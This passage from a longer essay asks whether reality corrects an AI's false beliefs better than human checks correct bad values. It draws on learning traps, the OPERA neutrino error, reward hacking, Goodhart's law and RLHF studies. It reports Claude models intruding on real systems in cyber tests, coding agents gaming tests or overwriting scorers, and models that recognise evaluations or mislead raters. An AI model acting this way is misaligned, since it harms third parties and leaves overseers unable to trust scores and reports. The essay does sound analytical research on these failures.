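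Denrell says that experiments support the effect in individuals, and researchers have used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who expects strangers to cheat avoids dealing with them, and so rarely meets the honest ones. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* reports evidence of a similar bias among people who attended to only some features of their options.

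### Trial by river

False beliefs can also persist because of how other people behave. In a self-confirming equilibrium, everyone does what seems best to them and has correct beliefs about what they see happen, but they may still be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. As *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* explains, people see the consequences of what they do, but they have to experiment to learn the consequences of anything else.

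Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, discuss the second law of the Babylonian code of Hammurabi, under which an accused man leapt into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he survived, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house. The law seems to assume that the guilty are more likely to drown. Fudenberg and Levine ask why the Babylonians used this procedure instead of teaching their children that lightning strikes criminals.

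They answer that young people would soon have found out the truth about the lightning. A patient young person has reason to try a few crimes, because learning that crime is safe would benefit them for life. Most who tried would find that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else.

The river belief is harder to test. Suppose accused people drown 60% of the time whether or not they are guilty, and an accuser loses 100 points if executed and gains 10 for naming an innocent enemy. An honest accuser has a 40% chance of execution and expects to lose 40 points. A lying accuser faces the same risk but gains 10, so lying is the better choice. But accusers who believe the innocent always survive expect to lose 90 points by lying, so they tell the truth.

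An accuser could discover that the belief is false by lying, but only gets the chance after a crime. Crimes are rare because honest accusers deter criminals, so an accuser who learned something by lying might not be able to use it for years. Fudenberg and Levine prove that even patient, rational people may therefore never experiment enough to overturn the belief. In general, they expect a false belief to last longer when testing it takes two unusual steps, which in this case are a crime and then a lie.

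They based the model only loosely on the code, so it doesn't show what Babylonians thought. The result also depends on people's starting beliefs, and the superstition collapses if crime is common enough for other reasons. Still, the model suggests that some false beliefs could help keep an AI honest. If the footbridge AI wrongly thinks the inspector tests every bolt, it will disclose the corrosion and never learn otherwise. But an AI that writes thousands of safety reports has many more chances to benefit from an experiment than a Babylonian witness had.

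### Predictions that make themselves true

Sometimes acting on a false belief makes it true. Suppose a sound bank keeps a fifth of its deposits in cash and lends out the rest. A rumour spreads that it is about to fail, and half the depositors ask for their money. The bank has to sell its loans quickly at a loss and fails. The rumour was false when it started, but the depositors who believed it got their money out, while those who correctly thought the bank was sound may have lost theirs.

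Other beliefs of this kind do good. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, describe work by the psychologist Carol Dweck and colleagues on students' ideas about intelligence. Students who think that intelligence can grow tend to work harder and get better grades. Students who were taught this theory improved their grades more than students who received only extra help. Because the benefit doesn't depend on whether the theory is true, as McKay and Dennett point out, good grades are weak evidence for it.

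### When experience teaches

A false belief can survive visible failures if nobody can tell what caused them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein studied the errors and successes of expert judgment, respectively. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition only if the environment is predictable enough and the expert has had a good opportunity to learn its patterns. They thought that firefighters and doctors work in fairly predictable environments, but that nobody can usefully predict the price of a single stock or distant political events. People can still learn in an uncertain environment such as poker, where good moves often lose but reliably improve a player's chances.

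Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback must be immediate and accurate. Many professionals don't get such feedback. *Expertise*, a set of notes on the subject, gives the examples of recruiters, who typically don't see how their hires perform, and judges, who get no rapid feedback on their parole decisions.

A recruiter who follows up every hire can still wrongly conclude that interviews identify good workers. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants would do the job well, and the recruiter chooses ten after interviews that reveal nothing about ability. On average eight of the ten will succeed, and the recruiter will probably credit the interviews. Choosing at random would have produced the same average, but the recruiter never sees how the ninety rejected applicants would have performed.

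False beliefs can also survive when people mistake the cause of an outcome. If a footbridge collapses under a crowd during a gale, investigators may blame the wind and never correct the designers' estimate of the crowd's weight. Doctors similarly credited bloodletting when patients recovered after it. A faulty gauge can hide a failure, and slow results can also make errors hard to find. An AI can learn within seconds that its code crashes, but it may have to wait fifteen years to learn whether bolts last as long as it predicted. By then, other engineers may have repainted the bridge and changed the road salt, making it hard to tell why the bolts lasted or failed.

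### Errors that pay

Accuracy isn't always what keeps an agent alive. Suppose an animal hears a rustle that may be a predator, and that staying when there is one costs 99 times as much as fleeing when there isn't. If p is the probability of a predator, fleeing is better whenever

99p > 1 − p

which means whenever p is above 1%. At a risk of 2%, the animal will flee for nothing 98% of the time, and it is still right to flee. Error management theory holds that evolution has therefore biased human judgment towards the cheaper mistake. Its supporters have used it to explain why people overestimate the danger from snakes and the chance that food is contaminated.

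McKay and Dennett reply that caution in action doesn't require a false belief. People look before crossing a road even when they are almost sure no car is coming. They believe only that there might be one, which is true. Evolution could likewise have produced animals that judge the risk correctly and flee even when it is low.

Feedback on behaviour may not distinguish a false belief from a preference for caution. An animal that mistakes every 2% risk of a predator for a 60% risk, and minds false alarms and missed predators equally, will run from the same rustles as one that judges the risk correctly but minds a missed predator 99 times as much as a false alarm. An AI that expects four hundred people on a festival footbridge will order the same steel as one that expects two hundred and doubles the figure for safety. This weakens Yudkowsky's contrast between beliefs, which he says have one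 right answer, and goals, which he says do not. An agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs and goals together, so it can succeed at one task while errors remain in both. Varied tasks help to expose the false belief, because the AI that really expects four hundred people would also order too many toilets for the festival.

McKay and Dennett reviewed many candidates for false beliefs that evolution might have favoured for their own sake, including religious beliefs, delusions and self-deception. They accepted only positive illusions, such as thinking too well of oneself, one's partner or one's chances of recovery. In findings they cite, 95% of people rated their partner above the average partner on intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and humour. McKay and Dennett suggest that such illusions help couples stay together long enough to raise children.

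The evidence on health includes a study of gay men who had been living with an AIDS diagnosis for about a year in the late 1980s. Those who accepted their coming death most realistically typically died nine months earlier than those who accepted it least, even after the researchers allowed for age, symptoms and other predictors. The researchers didn't assign anyone a belief, so some unmeasured difference between the men may explain part of the gap. Millikan (2010) questioned whether even positive illusions qualify as useful false beliefs. McKay and Dennett (2009) report in *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* that other commentators thought such beliefs were obvious and widespread.

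McKay and Dennett don't think the falsity of these beliefs is what makes them useful. Confidence in one's partner would presumably be just as useful if the partner deserved it. They also expect the tendency to hold such beliefs to stay limited, since people rash enough to ignore real dangers tend to die.

### Evidence that models explained away

Recent AI systems have also failed to draw obvious conclusions from the evidence they had. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first said that the models seemed to have believed their targets were part of the exercise. In a fuller assessment in September 2026, it said that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and concluded that their reasoning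 was biased towards continuing the task.

In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 rarely recognised new evidence as a sign of the real internet, doing so clearly after only 1% of its actions. Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% came from real systems. An unreleased research model stopped to test whether the internet was real, but concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It read 31% of the evidence from that period as signs of a real system, while separate copies of it read 66% that way.

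Evidence could hardly refute Mythos 5's belief that it was working in a simulation, because a perfect replica of the internet would look exactly like the real one. When security scanners examined its work, for example, Mythos 5 treated them as scripted characters in the exercise. The belief also did little to hinder the task. In five places, Mythos 5 reasoned that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

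The model may not have had a false belief. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that possibility more often but carried on at about the same rate. It abandoned its original route only when a message told it outright that the target was live on the public internet. Tools for reading the model's internal state gave weak signs of doubts it didn't express. The model's values may therefore have been partly at fault, in that it cared more about finishing the task than about whom it might harm.

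The research model stopped by itself after it recognised the name of a real company, but in replays from that point it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic found less biased reasoning in its later models and thinks changes to their training may be responsible. So even if the models' mistake was a false belief, correcting it for good probably depended on people noticing the problem and retraining the models.

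### Cheap errors and costly ones

Defenders of the asymmetry can reply that all these errors survive because they do the agent little harm. Learners who drop an option worth 0 lose nothing if the alternative is also worth 0. People would give up the belief about lightning because testing it is easy and profitable, while the belief about the river survives because accusers have little use for the truth. If an error starts to spoil an agent's plans, the agent has a reason to find it, as Bushnaq's model had a reason to recheck its logarithm. A capable agent could also learn about the hot stove effect and deliberately retry options it had rejected, but it would have no similar reason to look for faults in its final values.

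This reply explains many of the cases, but an error can cause large losses without producing any visible failure. If the earlier option instead gave +1 60% of the time and −1 otherwise, it would average 0.2 points a try, yet two thirds of learners who follow the same rule would eventually drop it. If their alternative gave nothing, each would miss out on about 200 points over the next thousand rounds, and nothing would go wrong in any particular round to alert them. Retrying would help, but learners who retry everything they have rejected will also waste many rounds on options they were right to reject.

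In a bank run, belief in a false rumour about the bank survives even though the harm is obvious. Depositors would be better off if they all trusted the bank, but anyone who trusts it alone may lose their savings. One depositor who realises the rumour is false can't stop the run, and may still be wise to join it.

The reply also covers only harm to the agent. Mythos 5's apparent mistake about the internet barely slowed its work, but other organisations had to deal with the intrusions. Likewise, if a designer gets paid before the bridge opens, a false crowd estimate may not harm the designer. A designer that doesn't care about the people on the bridge will have a reason to correct the estimate only if a court or a future client penalises it.

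Finally, an error may do no harm for years and then do great harm all at once. The estimate of two hundred people works on ordinary days, and each one makes it look more reliable. A false belief could also cause the kind of fatal first failure that Yudkowsky fears from bad values, leaving no one to learn from it.

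## How reality's verdict passes through tests, instruments and graders

A festival crowd loads the footbridge directly, but the designer learns the result only through a reading, a report or a score. Every other learner also depends on instruments and tests that people build, so one objection to the asymmetry is that reality's feedback may be as easy to distort as an inspector's opinion.

### From the event to the update

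Suppose the town fits strain gauges to the bridge and uses the readings to retrain the AI that designed it. The crowd bends the deck, a gauge measures the bending, and a computer records the reading. A program then scores the AI's prediction against that reading, and the training algorithm adjusts the AI's weights.

Every step from the gauge to the AI's update can fail. The gauge may have an upper limit, so that five hundred people give the same reading as three hundred. The computer may store hourly averages, which hide a ten-minute crush. The scoring program may give full marks to any prediction within 50% of the reading. Even if the score is accurate, the AI may learn the wrong lesson from it. It might learn to predict heavy loads whenever a request mentions a festival, but still underestimate the crowd at a firework display.

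People design tests, instruments and graders, just as they design inspections. A gauge still has an advantage over an inspector, because its reading doesn't depend on a report the AI wrote. That advantage shrinks if the AI can influence any step in the process, for example by choosing which readings to submit.

### Duhem's problem and a loose cable

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. Scientists derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and other theories. If the prediction fails, they can conclude only that at least one of these is false. When a bridge deck sags more than an AI predicted, the estimate of the crowd's load may be wrong, but the figure for the steel's stiffness or the gauge reading may be wrong instead.

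The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied physicists searching for gravitational waves in the 1970s, described a related problem he called the experimenter's regress. Physicists judge a detector by whether it gives the right result. But if they disagree about whether the waves exist, they can't know the right result until they have a detector they trust.

Both problems arose in September 2011, when physicists working on OPERA, a detector under a mountain in Italy, announced that neutrinos had apparently travelled faster than light. The neutrinos seemed to arrive from the CERN laboratory, about 730 kilometres away, some 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) too early. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) used 15,223 neutrino events and a survey of the distance accurate to 20 centimetres. Light covers about 18 metres in 60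 nanoseconds, so a surveying error was very unlikely to explain the result. The error could still have been in the clocks, the analysis or the theory of relativity, among other places.

Later that year the team used much shorter pulses of particles to time each neutrino separately. The neutrinos still seemed too fast, because the new test used the same faulty equipment. According to *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013), the 8.3-kilometre cable that carried the time signal to the detector was not properly connected, which delayed the signal by 73 nanoseconds. A miscalibrated clock had caused a smaller error in the opposite direction. After correcting for both, Adam and colleagues found that the neutrinos' travel time differed from light's by 6.5 nanoseconds, which is less than the measurement's uncertainty.

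Physicists confirmed the diagnosis with muons, particles from cosmic rays that passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector. *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012) reports that the two detectors' clocks had disagreed by about 73 nanoseconds from the middle of 2008 until the end of 2011. Because physicists could check OPERA's clock this way without knowing how fast neutrinos travel, the test offered a way out of Collins's regress. OPERA's follow-up paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012), reports that when CERN supplied a dedicated beam in May 2012, the neutrinos' arrival time differed from that expected at the speed of light by 0.6 nanoseconds, again within the uncertainty.

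The physicists corrected their mistake within months of announcing it, but they had a strong reason to look for one because the result contradicted relativity. By then the cable had been loose for about three years. If the fault had produced the speed everyone expected, it might have lasted much longer.

### How training amplifies a checker's mistakes

In a common version of training with verifiable rewards, a checker scores each of several attempts at a problem 1 or 0, and the update favours the attempts that score above the group's average. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that this method amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

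Random mistakes often do limited harm. Suppose a checker passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones. A right answer then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favours right answers, though with a weaker signal. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% after accurate rewards. A different model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

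Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. Suppose the footbridge AI's honest method of calculating loads passes the checker 60% of the time, while an exploit that fools the checker passes 95% of the time. The AI starts by using the exploit in one attempt in a thousand, so the odds of exploit to honest method are 1 to 999. If each update multiplies these odds by e^(0.95 − 0.60), or about 1.42, then after n updates

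odds = e^(0.35n) / 999

The two methods are equally common when 0.35n equals the natural logarithm of 999, about 6.91, which takes about 20 updates. The exploit accounts for 3% of attempts after ten updates and 97% after thirty. By then, the pass rate that the developers see has risen from 60% to 94%. If the exploit never gives a correct calculation and the honest passes are all correct, the true success rate has fallen from 60% to less than 2%.

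The same formula gives only about 40 updates for an exploit that starts at one attempt in a million. In practice it may take far longer, because training can reinforce only what the AI tries. With 256 attempts per update, the exploit would turn up about once every 3,900 updates. The formula also keeps the honest pass rate fixed at 60%. If training raised that rate to 95% before the exploit spread, the exploit would have no advantage.

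In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested how such flaws affect training. They altered an accurate checker to also pass any answer containing a particular word, then used it to train small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and mostly went on to reason correctly, but they stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they learned to write Python-like code and invent its output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% under the unaltered checker.

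The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. A model could collapse even if the checker seldom passed wrong answers at the start, because the outcome depended on how often the model initially produced the trigger and how much it gained by doing so. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject right answers in a certain format instead of passing wrong ones, the models learned to avoid that format and training was merely slower.

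### Coding agents and their tests

Egashira and colleagues deliberately added flaws to their checkers, but ordinary checkers already have many. Gupta and Joshi find that checkers for mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, as when a program doesn't treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. Tests for computer code more often accept faulty work. In one audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, an automated attacker found repairs that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks.

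Models don't always learn to exploit such flaws. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) distinguishes errors that researchers inject from those already present in a test suite in use. MBPP, a collection of short programming problems, has incomplete tests. Gupta and Joshi report that training with them inflated the reward but left accuracy on separate tests unchanged, and that the false passes did not grow over 800 updates. But in another experiment, a small model that could overwrite the program that scored it came to cheat in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

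Agents that work on longer programming tasks also exploit their scores. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) gave 13 coding agents 34 tasks with a public score they could see, and used a private score to measure how well they had really done. The agents exploited the public score in 403 of 1,326 runs, and 12 of the 13 did so at least once. Agents that ranked higher on the private score tended to exploit more, with a correlation of 0.72 after thirty rounds.

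*SpecBench* (2026) compared the rates at which agents' programs passed visible and hidden tests. Some agents copied the visible tests into a lookup table instead of writing the program. Others wrote features that worked separately but not together. In this study, weaker models had larger gaps between visible and hidden results. This seems to conflict with the finding that stronger agents exploit more, but they may both be true, since a gap can come from poor work as well as cheating.

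Developers can make an automatic test hard to fool, but they have to keep looking for its weaknesses. In 1,300 audited trials of very long programming tasks, *SWE-Marathon* (2026) found that agents persistently tried to cheat, but that no cheat the audit identified earned a reward. The developers had attacked their own tests before using them, restricted what the agents could access, and had another agent inspect some of the finished work.

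### Rewards that carry no information

A rising score may not show that a model learned from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, with rewards of decreasing quality and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
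|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The coin toss gave no information about which answers were right. Shao and colleagues suggest that training drew out an ability the model already had. Before training, the model reasoned by writing Python code, which it couldn't run, in 65% of its answers. It got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more, even with useless rewards. Llama and OLMo models, which had different habits, mostly gained little from useless rewards or got worse.

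Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the improvement to contamination, meaning that Qwen had probably seen many of the test problems before. On fresh problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that the prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some random updates then happen to reinforce. In its experiment, training a model on meaningless strings of text with random rewards gave sharply different results depending on whether the strings came with a mathematics instruction.

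These results give limited support to Bushnaq's claim that a flawed training environment can still produce a capable model. The useless rewards mostly improved scores on problems older than the model. On a 2025 competition that could not have been in Qwen's training data, these rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. A model still seems to need accurate feedback to learn something new.

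### Guessing and faulty answer keys

A grader that recognises every right answer can still reinforce a bad habit. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models state plausible falsehoods partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than a model gets for admitting ignorance.

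Suppose a wrong answer instead lost three points. A guess with probability p of being right would then earn p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 75%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, that give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The fault here is in the penalty that people set for errors, since an engineer who guesses the load on a bridge risks much more than a missed point.

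Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using software tools and web search, got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts who set those problems rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

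*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which graders had rejected a model's answers. It attributed 86 of the rejections to faults in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. If developers had used that answer key to train a model, they would have penalised it for correct answers.

The physicists could settle these disagreements by redoing the calculations, while two people who disagree about whether a report was candid enough may have no comparable way to check. This difference supports the view that reality corrects false beliefs more reliably than human sanctions correct bad values. But an audit that examines only rejected answers will miss any error that the model and the answer key share.

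### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Proof checkers come closest to being incorruptible graders. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a widely used system, a small program called the kernel does the checking, and neither persuasive writing nor a good reputation affects the result.

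Bushnaq had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a task that demands real skill. It became a test of this method in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of it in 17 million lines of Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains that volunteers certified the proof within about a day. They confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof.

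They used several checkers because a checker is also software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a spike in bugs found that year in Lean's kernel and other checkers, often with AI's help. He responded by creating one of the two checkers that come with a proof, relative to set theory, that they can never accept a false result. He had not seen an AI try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. However, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, trace at least three proofs claimed by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a bug in the software around the kernel. Because of the bug, that software reported success for proofs the kernel had not properly checked.

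Even a perfect kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its authors intended. Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, for example, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a careless translation can change a problem without any warning. In one benchmark problem, the translated conditions contradicted each other, which made the theorem trivial to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues automatically searched five benchmarks and their variants and got 4,833 warnings of possible faults, 398 of which a computer could confirm.

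Experts had vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis beforehand, but a critic objected that the proof relied on a geometric condition that the code defined as true. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, confirmed that the condition was there but explained that a trivial step doesn't invalidate a valid proof. To trust the result, people therefore have to understand the statement, but not all 17 million lines.

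A proof checker also doesn't test whether a proof's premises are true of the world. The footbridge AI could formally prove that its bridge will hold if no more than two people stand on each square metre. The proof would be valid, but the bridge would still collapse at the festival because the crowd there is denser than that.

### When the program runs for real

Defenders of the asymmetry can reply that fooling a test doesn't make a program work. A lookup table that holds the answers to the visible tests will fail as soon as a user enters something else, even if nobody suspected cheating. The loose cable likewise didn't change the neutrinos' speed, which other instruments could still measure. Usually, some further event could expose a faulty checker.

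This is a strong reply, but the further event may come late or go unnoticed. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* exposed the cheating, but researchers had to write them, so they are only indirect evidence of what ordinary use would reveal. When a program crashes, someone still has to work out whether the code, the computer or the user's data was at fault. Even then, the model will still tend to cheat until its developers retrain it.

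Physical failures can also expose the effects of bad values. If the footbridge AI hides the corrosion, the bolts will eventually fail, even if the inspector liked the report. But they would fail in the same way if the AI had honestly misjudged the effect of road salt, so investigators would need its calculations to tell whether the fault lay in its knowledge, skill or motives. If the town replaces the bolts before they fail, no accident will expose the omission.

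Developers can also run a hidden test of values by giving the AI a practice bridge with a flaw it has reason to hide, then checking whether it reports the flaw. Someone has to decide which omissions count as dishonest, and the AI may recognise the test, as Claude 4.6 often appeared to do in Apollo Research's evaluations. An AI that only wants to seem honest can then pass by reporting the flaw this once, whereas recognising a test of knowledge doesn't help a lookup table that lacks the answer.

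## What happens when a system is optimised for human approval

An AI can mislead its raters without recognising a test or planning to deceive anyone. If the argument for the asymmetry is right, this will happen wherever raters make consistent errors, and more capable systems will exploit more of those errors. Experiments since 2022 provide good evidence for the first prediction and mixed evidence for the second.

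### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law. The regressional form affects every inexact measure. The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller people tend to play better, but the tallest person available is rarely the best player.

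In the extremal form, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings stop tracking the damage the wind does.

The causal form occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades raises the average without helping the students learn.

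In the adversarial form, another agent uses the proxy for its own ends. The standard example, which may be a legend, is that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

All four could affect the footbridge AI's safety reports. Engineers' ratings vary from day to day. Polish may be a sign of careful work in reports people write, but not in reports an AI has optimised for polish. The AI could copy the headings of a thorough report without doing the checks, and it could leave out the corroding bolts to get the signature.

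### Picking the best of a thousand

The effect of noise is easy to calculate. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 reports and a rater picks the one with the highest score, where

score = true value + error

The true value and the error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0. The true value has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of σ². The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning report scores about 3.24 × √(1 + σ²). As Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explain, true value accounts for the same share of that score as it does of the variance, which is 1/(1 + σ²). Therefore

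average true value of the winner = 3.24 / √(1 + σ²)

If the error variance of the ratings is 1, the winning report scores about 4.6 and its true value is about 2.3. If the error variance is 9, the winner's score is higher, about 10.2, but its true value is lower, about 1.0.

This kind of noise makes further selection less effective but never harmful. With an error variance of 9, picking the best of a million reports would still raise the true value from 1.0 to about 1.5.

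The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, which means that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x², for any x above 1. Among 1,000 reports, about one will have an error above 32, while the best true value is only about 3.2, so the report with the largest error usually wins, whatever its quality. The winner's true value averages less than 0.1, or less than 0.01 if the rater picks from a million reports. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more generally that the gain in true value shrinks to nothing as selection gets stronger. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that when errors have a thick enough tail, true value falls as the score rises among the top scorers.

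Developers often try to limit such problems by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance with KL divergence, which compares how likely the old and new models are to produce each output. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors in the score have heavy tails. For example, a model that scores a million points on one output in every 10,000 raises its average by 100 points while behaving almost exactly as before.

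Even heavy-tailed error can't make the chosen report worse than an average one if the error is independent of quality. For that to happen, whatever raises the error must also tend to lower the value. Suppose polish takes the place of substance, so that

true value = substance − polish

score = substance + 2 × polish

If substance and polish are independent and each has a variance of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 reports has, on average, a substance of 1.45 and a polish of 2.90. Its true value is therefore, on average, 1.45 points lower than that of a report picked at random.

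Rating errors can also do damage when they are concentrated among middling outputs. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a rater judges very good and very bad outputs perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails. But the very highest scores go to middling outputs that the rater overrated by chance, so selecting only the top-scoring outputs does not improve quality.

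Kwa and colleagues studied the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, to find out which kind of error real reward models make. They also searched for strings that would score unusually high. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and the researchers found nothing close to a catastrophic exploit, though they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts. They concluded that when optimising against a reward model makes things worse, the likely reason is that the model's errors are linked to quality.

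### Reward models under pressure

The best-known measurements of this decline come from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one.

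The small models' scores kept rising. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one that the small model liked best, the large model's score followed a simple formula:

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, α measures how fast the gain grows at first, and β measures how quickly the small model's errors reduce it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. It falls back to zero when d is 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000.

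Larger reward models and more training data made the decline milder, and using a larger language model did not make it worse. A model with 6 billion weights reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between the two reward models' scores was about the same. This counts against the simple prediction that a more capable system will exploit a signal more. But Gao and colleagues warn that neither language model could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and that their formulas may not hold for systems that can.

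*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences. With these methods, smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how much the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion weights in place of people and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The pattern persisted when they added noise that reversed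 a third of the labels.

This gives developers a rough guide to how far they can optimise with the data they have. However, Aouad and colleagues found each peak by treating the large reward model's scores as the truth, and developers who train on human ratings have no such reference. Both studies measure only how far a reward model differs from its raters, so they can't detect errors that the raters themselves make.

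### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge models' answers to questions whose correct answers were known. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Models of human judgment supplied the reward for the answers. Programs earned reward by passing the two simplest tests in the dataset, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. After training, 35 hired readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

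| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. After training, they invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't making less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled the judges much less often.

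Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, that faults in the setup produced much of this effect. The code cut the passages so short that, for about 86% to 88% of the questions, the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model was never given the passages, so it could reward arguments only for sounding good. In the one setting they re-ran, they supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

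Researchers reran part of Wen and colleagues' study with a newer model. When they reinstated the cuts that removed information, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues told them that the information was left out deliberately, because human judges often lack information too. The researchers didn't repeat the study with human judges, and they accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people.

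The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training usually makes models misleading. It also shows that the danger is greatest when the reward model lacks the passage, because the model being trained can then improve only by sounding right. When the passage was available, being right was a good way to earn the reward. The town's inspector, who reads about the bolts but never sees the corrosion calculations, is in much the same position as a reward model without the passage.

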